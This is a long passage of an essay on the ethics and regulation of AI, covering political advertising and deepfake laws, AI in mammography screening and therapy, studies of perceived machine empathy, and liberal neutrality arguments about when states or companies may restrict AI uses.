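The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label showing who sponsored them and whether they were targeted at particular groups. Advertisers may not use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, to profile people and target ads at them. Sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for ads in the three months before an election. These rules apply whether a person or a program made the ad. Their stated aims include letting people make an informed choice and preventing foreign interference. Both views of democracy can support these aims.

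The limits on targeting protect privacy, but they may do little about persuasive chatbots, since personal tailoring added little in the *Science* study. The sponsor's name may matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought a chatbot was politically biased. A label that names a chatbot's sponsor may therefore make voters warier than one that only identifies it as a chatbot.

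*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that no US federal law specifically governs AI in political campaigns. More than twenty states have passed laws on election deepfakes. Most of these laws either ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election or require a label. California went further in 2024, with one law that let people sue over deceptive election content and another that made large platforms remove it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both, the first because it violated freedom of speech and the second because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

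Mendez thought, as the Supreme Court had in *Brown v. Hartlage*, that the answer to false political speech was usually more speech. That reasoning fits a parody that millions of people can see and Harris's campaign can answer, but it fits private conversations with a chatbot much less well. More speech also wouldn't have helped the New Hampshire voters if they had stayed home before anyone could correct the calls. A narrow law against lying to people about when or how to vote is easier to defend than a broad one against deceptive images of candidates, and courts can apply it without deciding what democracy is for.

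AI companies can restrict more than American governments can, because the First Amendment doesn't bind them. In its October 2025 usage policies, OpenAI prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, as well as election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting. It had said in January 2024 that it would not allow campaigning tools until it knew more about how persuasive they might be. That reason is consequentialist, so the company would have to reconsider if the tools turned out to be harmless. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025 because the ban had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, but the company continued to prohibit deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters for campaigns.

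Neither company's explanation depends on the idea that citizens should judge for themselves. OpenAI's ban still partly protects their ability to do so, because it covers honest campaign chatbots as well as dishonest ones. But it also stops a candidate with no staff from using the tool to compete with a rich opponent, and a campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot can find one elsewhere. In the *Science* study, extra training made a small open model, of a kind anyone can download and run, as persuasive as a much larger OpenAI model.

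## AI in medicine and therapy

A health service provides two goods, effective treatment (including diagnosis) and care from another person, and AI could improve one while degrading the other. A woman who has a mammogram wants to know whether she has cancer. Letting a program examine the scan takes away nothing she wanted to do herself, whereas a citizen who lets a program vote for her gives up her part in governing. If the woman does have cancer, she will probably want a person to tell her and to be sorry about it.

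### Finding cancers

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this method or to one in which a program was used to determine whether one or two radiologists should read each image and to highlight suspicious areas.

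In one screening trial, radiologists with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it. False alarms were equally rare in both groups. Cancers that screening missed and that were found before the woman's next appointment were 12 percent less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. That difference was not statistically significant, since the true figure could plausibly lie between 35 percent fewer and 18 percent more. But the researchers had set out to test whether AI was no more than 20 percent worse, and the result was within that limit. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

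A hospital that refused to use an AI tool for reading mammograms on the grounds that it degrades medicine would struggle to say what it was protecting. Most women never meet the people who read their mammograms, so a more accurate reading is simply better for them. The hospital would also have to justify its refusal to the women whose cancers it missed as a result, about seven in every hundred women with breast cancer.

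A radiologist may well lose something if the program leaves her less skilled reading to do, which she might regard as a good internal to her work, in MacIntyre's sense. But patients do not have mammograms to give radiologists satisfying work, and much of the reading is dull. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, in screening programmes that are short of staff.

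She has a better argument if doctors who rely on AI get worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. Some of the evidence of harm also comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI for some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics adopted AI to 22.4 percent afterward. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, hospitals could have doctors do some of the work without it to stay in practice.

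Radiologists read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so it does not show what would happen if a program decided alone. Even if a program proved better alone, a woman might still want a doctor who would answer for a missed cancer. A hospital could assign her such a doctor without requiring the doctor to read the image.

### Treatment that depends on care

Even firm opponents of machine empathy accept AI in diagnosis. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, object only to its use where a patient needs empathy. But they argue that empathy makes treatment work better. Patients often hint at a worry and tell the full story only if the doctor seems to feel its importance. Patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations, and they are more likely to follow them if they trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried about them. Cancer patients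 who sense their doctor's empathy seek treatment and support more actively.

*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* argues that current AI systems have a very limited ability to empathise because they have no first-hand experience of human interests. This might affect diagnosis when a system has to work out what a patient means by saying she is exhausted, though it hardly matters when the system is looking for a tumour.

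These claims are about results, so they could turn out to be false. Some patients may tell a machine more than they would tell a doctor. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, did not want to tell a human doctor certain things "for risk of being judged".

Treatment and care are hardest to separate in therapy, where the relationship is supposed to be part of the treatment. Yirmiya and Fonagy, two psychologists at University College London, emphasise "epistemic trust", roughly a patient's willingness to believe and learn from what her therapist tells her. A chatbot may be able to earn some of this trust. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults. People with depression who used it reported that their symptoms fell by 51 percent on average. Users rated their bond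 with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. However, the comparison group was on a waiting list and staff monitored the conversations, so the trial does not show that Therabot works as well as a therapist or is safe without supervision.

If a later trial showed both, a critic would have to argue that care from a person is worth having even when it does not improve anyone's symptoms. Many people believe this about care for the dying. In March 2019, at a hospital in Fremont, California, a doctor speaking by video from a screen on a wheeled robot told 78-year-old Ernest Quintana that he did not have long to live. His family objected that no one had come into the room to tell him, not that the prognosis was wrong. The doctor was human, so AI was not the problem, but the family would have had even more reason to complain if a program had delivered the news.

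### The same reply under two labels

Psychologists have varied whether supportive messages, like paintings and poems, are labelled as the work of a human or of AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues did this in nine studies with 6,282 people, published in 2025. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports that people who thought a reply came from AI mainly doubted that the writer shared their feelings or wanted to help. Participants were also willing to wait for a human reply when they could have had one from AI immediately.

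Those studies were about everyday emotional support. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, ran a similar experiment on medical advice. They asked 1,454 Americans to imagine being a patient who had posted a question on an internet forum, then to rate one reply. The table shows the average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Actual author | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
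|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the label moved the rating by about a third of a point at most, while changing the actual author moved it by about a point. The comparison puts physicians at a disadvantage, because these ones were answering strangers on a public forum and their replies came across as rushed. The estimate of the label's effect is also uncertain. The researchers excluded people who misremembered which author the label named, and about twice as many participants remained in the groups told it was a physician. If the groups were originally the same size, the remaining participants may have differed between groups in other ways.

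Festor and colleagues found a weaker effect when people rated relationship advice. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no clear difference. In the second, with 500 people, the label appeared on every page. Participants rated advice labelled as AI-generated 3.60 out of 5 for quality and advice labelled as human 3.91. They also thought the author of the AI-labelled advice shared less of the recipient's emotion. In both experiments, participants rated advice actually written by AI higher for quality than advice written by humans. The researchers had picked the most human-sounding texts, which may have made the label matter less.

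Ratings may not capture everything people want, so Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. Across four studies, participants chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, though they rated the AI's replies as more empathic. In the last study, 148 people described events in their own lives, such as troubles at work, and received replies written for them. They chose a human 58 percent of the time. The human replies came from strangers, and people might have rated a reply from a friend or their regular doctor more highly.

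The results support offering patients a choice, since many prefer a person and a large minority do not. They are weaker evidence about what patients are owed, because someone can accept that a chatbot would word the reply better and still think a patient needs another person to hear and understand her bad news.

### Whether a machine can empathise

Montemayor and colleagues argue that machine empathy is impossible in principle. They distinguish recognising what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and being moved to help. They accept that AI may become good at recognition, but point out that psychopaths are good at it too. In their view, a doctor who empathises imagines what this moment is like for this patient, guided by her own emotional response, whereas AI can only apply general rules to the case. They call simulated empathy "the opposite of empathy", because it stirs up feelings in the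 patient when nobody is emotionally attuned to the patient.

They reject the reply that a convincing substitute would be good enough, because they argue that a system with no motives of its own could only help a patient by accident. This argument is weak, since a program that identifies what is worrying patients in case after case is not succeeding by accident, any more than a mammography program that keeps finding tumours. They also say that a person who empathises does not need any "qualitative states" (states that feel like something), which is hard to reconcile with their claim that real empathy has to be experienced.

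The medical benefits of empathy depend on what patients perceive, so a good enough imitation might provide them. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A critic who says that AI cannot empathise because it cannot feel is therefore setting a higher standard than doctors usually have to meet, since a doctor near the end of a twelve-hour shift may say the right things without feeling anything.

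The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, makes a different argument, about what people learn from receiving empathy. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote two reasons she gave in 2023 for valuing human empathy. The first is that people who know AI wrote the words cannot feel that anyone shares their pain. The second is that AI's sympathy takes no time or emotion, so it does not show that they matter to anyone. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry proposes that human empathy also leads people to expect closeness and commitment in the future.

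Tagesson and Stenseke reply that a parent's empathy is valuable whatever the child thinks of it, and that attitudes to AI can change. They imagine a program that treats one person as more important than anyone else, but this does not fully answer Perry, because the program would still give up nothing for that person. Wenger's results are a bigger problem for Perry's argument, because participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. However, the participants may have been judging the length and polish of the replies without considering what effort means for a machine.

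Perry's account also fits friends better than clinicians. A therapist charges for the hour and then sees someone else, so her sympathy is weak evidence that she will become close to the patient. But she has a duty to keep his secrets and to act if his life is in danger, and she can lose her licence if she neglects him. A company could take on some of these duties for its chatbot, but the patient would then be relying on the company, not on anyone who had listened to him.

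*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, considers what people gain from AI's expressions of empathy, leaving aside whether AI can empathise. They note that AI does not get tired, and that in their own informal tests ChatGPT did not favour one ethnic or religious group over another. They also warn that unconditional support can encourage harmful behaviour, and they share the concern of critics of AI companions that people who get used to tireless sympathy may value human sympathy less. They consider it dishonest to hide from people that the sympathy comes from AI.

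The corruption objection applies when a patient reasonably wants to be understood by someone and an AI system provides no such person, whether or not machine empathy is possible in principle. In *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, Karola Kreitmair calls the missing element recognition. She argues that patients can justifiably expect mutual recognition in a clinical encounter, and that honesty and respect for their autonomy depend on it. Her argument is persuasive when a patient is learning that she will not recover, or has spent a year telling a therapist about her childhood, but it matters much less when she wants to know whether she can take two medicines together.

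### Unfair programs and unfair refusals

A hospital program used the cost of care as a measure of illness to choose patients for extra help. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those selected instead of 17.7 percent. The researchers and the program's maker reduced the bias by 84 percent by having the program predict health as well as cost.

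That repair resolves a fairness objection while keeping the program in use. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from such tools. Newer programs need the same scrutiny. Han and colleagues cite a test of four language models in which each model sometimes repeated discredited beliefs about race and medicine.

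Medical rules can also be unfair when no computer is involved. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, describes an American policy that allocated kidneys to maximize the healthy years gained from each one. Good tissue matches help a kidney last, and most donors were white, so Black patients received fewer transplants even though the policy did not mention race. Heinrichs argues that algorithms can measure such effects and so help people correct them.

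Even an unbiased program could divide patients by income. An insurer might pay for a therapy chatbot but charge patients $150 for each hour with a human therapist. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* mentions a psychiatrist who would feel lonely if they sought help and were offered a robot. Under this plan, only patients who could not afford the $150 would have to accept the chatbot. Insurance that covered a human therapist would resolve their complaint.

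Comparisons between AI and overworked doctors can make replacing doctors with AI look better than it is. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* combined 13 studies and found that chatbots scored about two points higher for empathy on a ten-point scale. The studies used only text, and the raters were generally not the patients. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* blames health systems that prevent doctors from showing empathy, and suggests using AI for paperwork to give doctors more time. An insurer that gives doctors seven minutes per patient should not use their poor bedside manner to justify replacing them.

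Refusing to let people use AI can be unfair too. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government counts as short of mental health professionals. For many of them, no therapist is available as an alternative to a chatbot. If a state bans the chatbot to preserve the human character of therapy, they lose some help without gaining a therapist, while people who already have therapists lose nothing. A fairer policy would let patients keep their place in the queue for a therapist while they use a chatbot. Han and colleagues add that nobody should have to accept contact with AI to get necessary care.

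### The reasons for restricting AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois became one of the first states to restrict AI therapy. Its law allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, and for some other support if they remain responsible for it. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself or detect clients' emotions. Companies may not offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

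The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. That is a consequentialist reason, but the law would still ban a program that did better than therapists in every trial, because only a person can hold the licence. Legislators could reply that they also forbid talented people to practise without one. That is a reasonable answer for now, but those people can train and take the exams, while a program has no way to qualify under the law.

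The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so the state is not trying to reserve all comfort for professionals. The law may also have the odd result that a woman can still tell a general chatbot about her depression if its maker does not present it as therapy, while a company that has carefully tested a chatbot for treating depression cannot offer it to her as treatment.

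Other states have acted mainly against deception. In June 2025, Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI systems can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies may do with users' information. In October 2025, California prohibited AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A chatbot that disclosed that it was AI and protected its users' privacy could meet the main requirements in Utah and California even if no human ever knew that its users were unhappy.

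None of these laws gives a patient the right to have a person tell her that she is dying. A rule creating that right would protect care directly and could leave her free to use AI for everything else. If it also required the person to be in the room, it would have applied to the hospital in Fremont, even though that hospital did not use AI to deliver the news.

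## Whether a state or a company may act on the charge of degradation

A law that gave patients the right to hear from a person that they are dying would give legal force to a contested view of good care. Suppose the view is correct, and having a program deliver such news degrades the care however well the message is worded. Legislators would still have to decide whether that degradation is a reason for them to act.

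Sandel gave two reasons why a morally wrong sale need not be illegal. The moral and practical harms of a ban can outweigh its benefits, and there may be better ways to discourage the practice. He wanted lawmakers to treat the moral status of a sale as one consideration among others. Many liberals would reject even that, because they think lawmakers should not consider degradation at all.

### The right to be crude

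In her reply to Sandel in Boston Review, Satz asks whether anyone really wants to ban buying wedding toasts or giving cash as presents. A liberal society gives people "the right to be crude", even though such things may be tasteless. A best man who reads out a chatbot's toast has the same right. Satz contrasts the toast with lobbyists buying political influence. When a wealthy few can sway political decisions, everyone else has to live with the results, so the state has a reason to step in on grounds of fairness rather than degradation.

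Her example does not show that degradation never counts, since there are other reasons not to police wedding toasts. Officials would have to find out who wrote each one, and little is at stake. Legal moralists, who think wrongdoing gives the state some reason to forbid an act, can agree with her about toasts because they accept that considerations such as privacy and liberty can outweigh that reason (*The Limits of Law*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The British judge Patrick Devlin, the best known of them, thought adultery was wrong but did not think it should be a crime.

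*Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (Feinberg 1987) defends the opposing view, that only harm or offence to other people can justify a criminal ban. Feinberg distinguishes evils that give someone a grievance from "free-floating" evils that wrong nobody, such as secretly mistreating a corpse or squashing beetles in the wild on a whim. Suppose a widower spends his evenings talking to a program that imitates his late wife, who had told him she wouldn't mind. If this degrades mourning, the evil is free-floating, because nobody has a grievance.

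Feinberg argues that retribution makes little sense as a reason to punish such acts. Retribution originally meant making a wrongdoer suffer for what he did to someone, and these acts have no victim. That is a good reply to people who want the widower to get what he deserves, but not to a legal moralist who wants a ban only to discourage others. The argument also concerns criminal punishment, so a health service cannot use it to decide whether to pay for programs that imitate the dead.

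### Neutrality and its critics

The principle of neutrality covers grants and public services as well as crimes. In one common version, the state should not justify its actions by appealing to ideas of the good life that reasonable people disagree about. *Liberal neutrality on the good* describes supporters of neutrality as generalising religious tolerance. If the state should not tell citizens that Catholic mourning is better than Buddhist mourning, perhaps it should not tell them that mourning alone is better than mourning with a program.

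The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) sets out two arguments for neutrality. Charles Larmore argues that because people can think and act for reasons, respecting them means being able to justify political principles to them as well as to ourselves. The widower could reject a restriction that rests on an idea of mourning he does not share. Jonathan Quong argues that when a state steers adults towards better pursuits, it presumes that some of them are not fully capable of forming and revising their own idea of a good life. He thinks this denies their equal status, even if the state uses money instead of penalties.

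Joseph Raz, the leading critic of neutrality, replies that we owe respect to people, not to their current opinions. People can change their minds, so a state that gives the widower its reasons is treating him as someone who can think. Presuming that he might be mistaken is not obviously insulting either, since the state presumes the same about citizens who object to a tax because they have a different idea of justice. Quong answers that people who argue about tax can at least share the aim of treating one another fairly, while people who argue about mourning may have no common aim.

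Raz is a perfectionist, meaning that he thinks governments should help people lead good lives. He counts autonomy as part of a good life, by which he means being able to choose among enough worthwhile options. Some of those options need public support, and he warns that strict neutrality would endanger "many cherished aspects of our culture". But he opposes using coercion against harmless wrongs, because he thinks coercion invades autonomy indiscriminately. Prison, for example, cuts a person off from good options as well as bad ones.

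Many penalties are much milder than prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the footballer Jermaine Pennant, who played top-division matches wearing an electronic tag after a drink-driving conviction. A modest fine on a company that sold imitation spouses would leave everyone with plenty of worthwhile options. Raz also thinks that coercion expresses disrespect and domination. That objection would apply to the fine, but it would apply equally to fines for harmful acts, so it does not explain why only harmful acts should be penalised.

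### Where the state has to take a side

Sandel thinks the state often cannot be neutral, and in *Justice* (2009) he uses same-sex marriage as an example. A state could avoid judging what marriage is for by not recognising any marriages and leaving them to churches and other private groups. But most people on both sides want the state to honour the unions they think deserve it, so they have to argue about the purpose of marriage.

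The example shows that neutrality can require more sacrifice than people will accept, but not that it is impossible. For many uses of AI, neutrality requires very little sacrifice. A state that lets the widower use his program has not declared it a good way to mourn.

Neutrality is much harder when the state provides the good itself. A state school has to decide whether teachers will read pupils' essays, and it can't decide sensibly without some view of what the essays are for. A government can't hold an election without deciding who may cast a vote. A government that refuses to let software vote on citizens' behalf is deciding how its own institution works, and citizens can still let software choose their holidays or novels.

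Whether a neutral state may forbid voting by software depends on its reason. Sandel's modest republicans value civic virtue because a society whose citizens ignore the public good will not stay free for long. His stronger republicans think that taking part in politics is itself part of a good life, because it develops capacities for judgement and compromise that would otherwise go unused. A neutral state could act on the modest reason, since even people who find politics dull want to keep their freedom. It could not act on the stronger reason, because some reasonable people think they can live well without politics. But the modest reason is partly a prediction, so its supporters need evidence that governments would become less accountable if software did the voting.

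A state might require public school teachers to read students' essays themselves, because future citizens need practice in persuading another person. That reason would not justify stopping a private tutor from using a program to mark extra homework.

### Degradation restated as harm

A critic who accepts that only harm justifies coercion can try to show that degradation harms people. For example, a bereaved woman who can no longer trust any letter of condolence has lost something valuable because of what other people did.

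Devlin made a much larger claim of this kind, that a shared morality holds a society together and that the society may use the law to protect it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a society can change its morality without falling apart. Customs change too, and nobody suffered an injury when the Victorian custom of writing to the bereaved on black-edged paper died out.

Feinberg counts a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it results from wrongdoing. A shopkeeper whose rival sells better goods may lose his living, but his rival has not harmed him. If the woman's friends tell her openly that they now leave condolences to a program, she has lost something, but they had no duty to keep writing their own. If they pretend to have written the letters, she can complain of deception. People who write their own letters can complain too, because the fakes make readers suspicious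 of theirs. Restating degradation as harm therefore works best against concealed uses of AI, and it gives more support to a duty to disclose them than to a ban.

Raz defines harm more broadly, as reducing a person's prospects. On his definition, the disappearance of human therapists could harm patients even if nobody deceived them. But he requires only an adequate range of worthwhile options, so losing a single practice may not be enough.

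Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, warns that almost anyone can now argue from harm. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to shut their liquor stores and bars. Mayor Richard Daley called this "a quality of life issue, not an attempt to impose prohibition". Harcourt found that in debates about pornography, prostitution and drugs, too, people who would once have appealed to morality now appealed to harm. The harm principle therefore no longer rules out much regulation, and once both sides can point to real harms, it gives no guidance on which harms matter more.

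A critic who appeals honestly to harm will drop her objection if the harm stops, and will object to the same harm from other causes. The appeal to harm behind the Chicago closures looks fairly honest by this standard, because the closures left people free to drink at home, where they would not disturb the neighbourhood. A critic who says that AI condolences destroy trust, but would still ban them if every one carried a clear label, has some other objection. It may be a good one, but she should state it and answer the arguments for neutrality.

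### Who is doing the restricting

A chess federation can forbid players to consult a computer during a game, although some reasonable people would enjoy chess played that way. Those people can hold their own tournaments. The demand for neutrality applies to legislatures because they can force everyone to obey, including people who can't realistically leave. A voluntary group has much less power, and it often exists because its members share a view about what is worth doing. Bandcamp and the Nebula Awards can therefore take sides about what music and fiction are for. They still owe people clear rules, and they owe anyone accused of using AI a fair hearing.

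A public body has to decide how to run its services. A public hospital that requires doctors to deliver bad news in person is mainly telling its staff how to do their jobs. But patients pay for the hospital through their taxes and may have no other hospital nearby, so it should base the rule on what patients need and make exceptions for those who would rather hear it from a program.

Professional bodies vary in how much power they have. A medical society that advises doctors to write their own letters to bereaved families acts like a club. If it can take away a doctor's licence for using a program to write them, it exercises power that the state gave it. It should then have to show that the rule protects patients or their families, not just doctors' idea of dignified work.

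AI companies are harder to classify. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults on ChatGPT. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that Altman, the company's chief executive, answered critics by saying that it was "not the elected moral police of the world". But a company needs no electoral mandate to decline to make something, and Bandcamp had none. OpenAI had already made such choices. 404 Media recounts an interview two months earlier in which Altman, while discussing the company's temptations, was asked for an example of a decision it had made. He said that it had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet.

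Altman's remark is stronger as a point about power. When Bandcamp bans AI music, Telisha Jones can still release her songs on other services. If every large streaming service adopted the same ban, she would lose most of her listeners, even though each company was only deciding for its own site. Similarly, if the few leading AI companies all refused to help with something, their refusal would work much like a law nobody voted for. Altman compared his policy to R-rated films. An industry body, not the government, rates American films, yet many cinemas will not show a film with the strictest rating. Models that people can download and run themselves weaken the AI companies' power, though mostly for users with some technical skill.

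A company does not have to produce whatever its customers ask for just because it has market power. A chatbot composes text rather than only carrying its customers' words as a telephone company does, so the chatbot's maker has a better claim to decide what it will write. That claim is weaker when the company tells thousands of other businesses what they may build with its models. A dominant company that worries about degradation could also change what its chatbot does by default. When a user requests a condolence letter, the chatbot could first ask what he remembers about the person who died, then write the letter even if he would rather not say.

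### From labels to bans

The table lists five measures a government could take, starting with the one that usually leaves people most free. The example is therapy by chatbot.

| Measure | What the government does | What a patient can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Label | makes the chatbot disclose that it is a program | use it or look for a therapist |
| Right to a human alternative | makes insurers that offer the chatbot offer a therapist too | choose either |
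| Reserved human spaces | keeps some clinics free of chatbots | use a chatbot elsewhere |
| Withdrawal of subsidy | stops paying for the chatbot | use it at her own expense |
| Prohibition | forbids companies to offer it | see a therapist, if she can find one |

A neutral state can readily require labels on AI therapy, because they help people act on their own views about therapy. For the same reason, labels don't prevent degradation that the user knows about and accepts. A right to a human alternative also leaves the judgement to patients, but somebody has to pay for it, and patients can't use it where there are no therapists.

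In her reply to Sandel, Satz accepts that people need some space reserved for dealing with one another outside the market, but she doubts that we can use worries about corruption to decide which goods belong there. She would look at a market's effects, and if it greatly increased the supply of something people need, she would see a strong initial case for allowing it. By that reasoning, it would be hard to justify reserving all therapy for human therapists where patients wait months to see one. It would be easier to justify reserving the delivery of a terminal diagnosis for doctors, because it takes up little of their week.

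Withdrawing a subsidy leaves everyone legally free to use a chatbot, but for a patient who cannot afford it, the withdrawal may be no different from a ban. Philosophers also disagree about whether the state may use money to favour one way of living. Rawls required shared reasons only for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so on his view a legislature could fund human artists because it thinks their work is better. Quong thinks Rawls was too permissive. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* discusses Joseph Chan's 2000 proposal that the state may promote the good life as long as its measures are moderate.

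Jeremy Waldron objects that a government manipulates people when it changes the costs of their options to influence how they live. George Sher replies that every government affects people's preferences and incentives, whether it means to or not. Sher is right, but a patient may still mind being steered on purpose. She has less reason to mind if the government explains what it is doing and leaves her an affordable choice.

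Prohibition is the hardest measure to justify on grounds of degradation alone, and it may make matters worse. Legal scholars have long observed that when the state bans something people will seek out anyway, suppliers willing to break the law take over the trade. Someone who wants to talk to a chatbot about her depression will probably find one, and if careful companies can't offer one, she may end up using one that nobody has tested.

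## Writing degradation and expressive harm into laws and usage policies

A legislature that wants to restrict degradation must write a rule that people can follow. Suppose it forbids employers from using AI "in ways that degrade condolence". A manager writing to the widow of a colleague who died in an accident at work could not tell from those words whether she may use a program to correct her grammar, nor could an inspector tell afterwards whether she had broken the law.

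### The parts of a workable rule

A better rule would require a manager who knew the dead worker to visit or telephone his family within a week. This rule identifies a good, the employer's condolences, and protects one feature of it by ensuring that someone who knew him speaks to his family. The company could let a program write everything else. An outsider could check whether the visit or call took place. The law would also have to appoint someone to settle disputes, perhaps a labour inspector, and provide a remedy, perhaps an order to send the manager in person.

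This rule will sometimes give the wrong result. A manager who reads from a script and feels nothing will comply, while one who writes a thoughtful letter instead of calling will break the law. Legislators accept this because an inspector can check a telephone record but not a manager's sincerity. But they have to choose carefully which checkable feature to require. A rule that letters must be handwritten would be just as easy to enforce, but a manager could obey it by copying out a chatbot's draft.

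Expressive harm is much harder to fit into such a rule. Suppose the law forbade housing offices to use AI in ways that show contempt for applicants. The good is hard to name, because an office provides homes and decisions about homes, and respect is a way of providing them rather than a separate good. The feature to protect lies in the office's reasons for using the program. A rejection letter doesn't reveal those reasons, so it can't serve as the observable sign. Whoever decides the case has to judge either the officials' attitude or the public meaning of a machine's decision, which may change within a few years. A remedy is also hard to find, because money makes up for a lost home better than for an insult, and a court-ordered apology mainly shows that the office is complying with the order.

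Courts can sometimes get round these difficulties by inferring a city's or an employer's purpose from what it did, as judges do in discrimination cases. They could ask whether the housing office ignored mistakes it knew about. But that takes lawyers and months of evidence, and it doesn't help a clerk who needs to know beforehand whether she may switch the program on. A rule requiring particular acts, such as correcting a reported mistake within ten days, would be more useful. Officials could comply and still hold applicants in contempt, but the applicants would be treated better.

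### Fifty pence a night

A person who can't turn her objection into a rule may be tempted to restate it as a financial cost. The older fellows of St Anne's did this when they objected to overnight guests by complaining about hot water and mattresses instead of sexual morality. Their restated complaint had everything a workable rule needs. The rule would protect the college's budget, the number of guests would indicate the harm, the bursar could decide, and a fee of fifty pence a night would be a complete remedy.

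The fee did not address the fellows' real objection. It may even have made things worse, because, as Sandel recalls, the next day's headline in the *Guardian* was "St. Anne's Girls: Fifty Pence a Night". The fellows had wanted the college to disapprove of overnight visits, and it now seemed to be selling them. Once they restated their objection as one about costs, it no longer distinguished forbidding visits from charging for them, and a guest could have answered it by promising to skip his bath and sleep on the floor.

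The same could happen with AI. Suppose a law treated being laid off by a program as an injury and set the compensation at $500. A manager who disliked laying people off in person could then pay $500 to have a program do it, and might feel that nothing more was owed to the employee.

Still, the fee let people at the college who disagreed about sex compromise without deciding who was right. According to Sandel, the old rules were rarely enforced, so the fellows may have given up little. Restating an objection as a cost does the most harm when the people objecting could have won by giving their real reasons.

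### What general AI laws count as harm

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than most laws to restricting uses of AI because they insult people. Its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding on their own, cover psychological and societal harm as well as physical and economic harm. They also describe the banned practices as conflicting with respect for human dignity.

One of the banned practices is using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use cameras and AI to infer whether its call-centre staff are bored. The recitals give several reasons: the science is weak, people from different cultures show emotion differently, the results may be discriminatory, and the systems are intrusive where one side already has power over the other. If the systems became equally accurate for everybody, the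 first three reasons would lose most of their force, but the last would get stronger because a worker has more to fear from an employer who can actually tell what she feels.

Dignity is among the reasons for this ban but isn't part of the test for breaking it. This makes the ban workable, because a regulator has to establish only what the system did and where, not whether anybody felt degraded. But it also makes the ban's boundary arbitrary. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices, so the ban doesn't cover a program that infers a worker's mood from her emails, though she might find it just as intrusive.

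Elsewhere, the Act's restrictions mostly depend on harm. Its ban on manipulative systems applies only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Its high-risk list, which covers areas such as hiring, education, public benefits and the courts, is based on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A recital on courts states that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity", which sounds like a claim about what justice is. But the binding articles allow AI in courts under conditions, much as they do in hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, without changing the existing bans.

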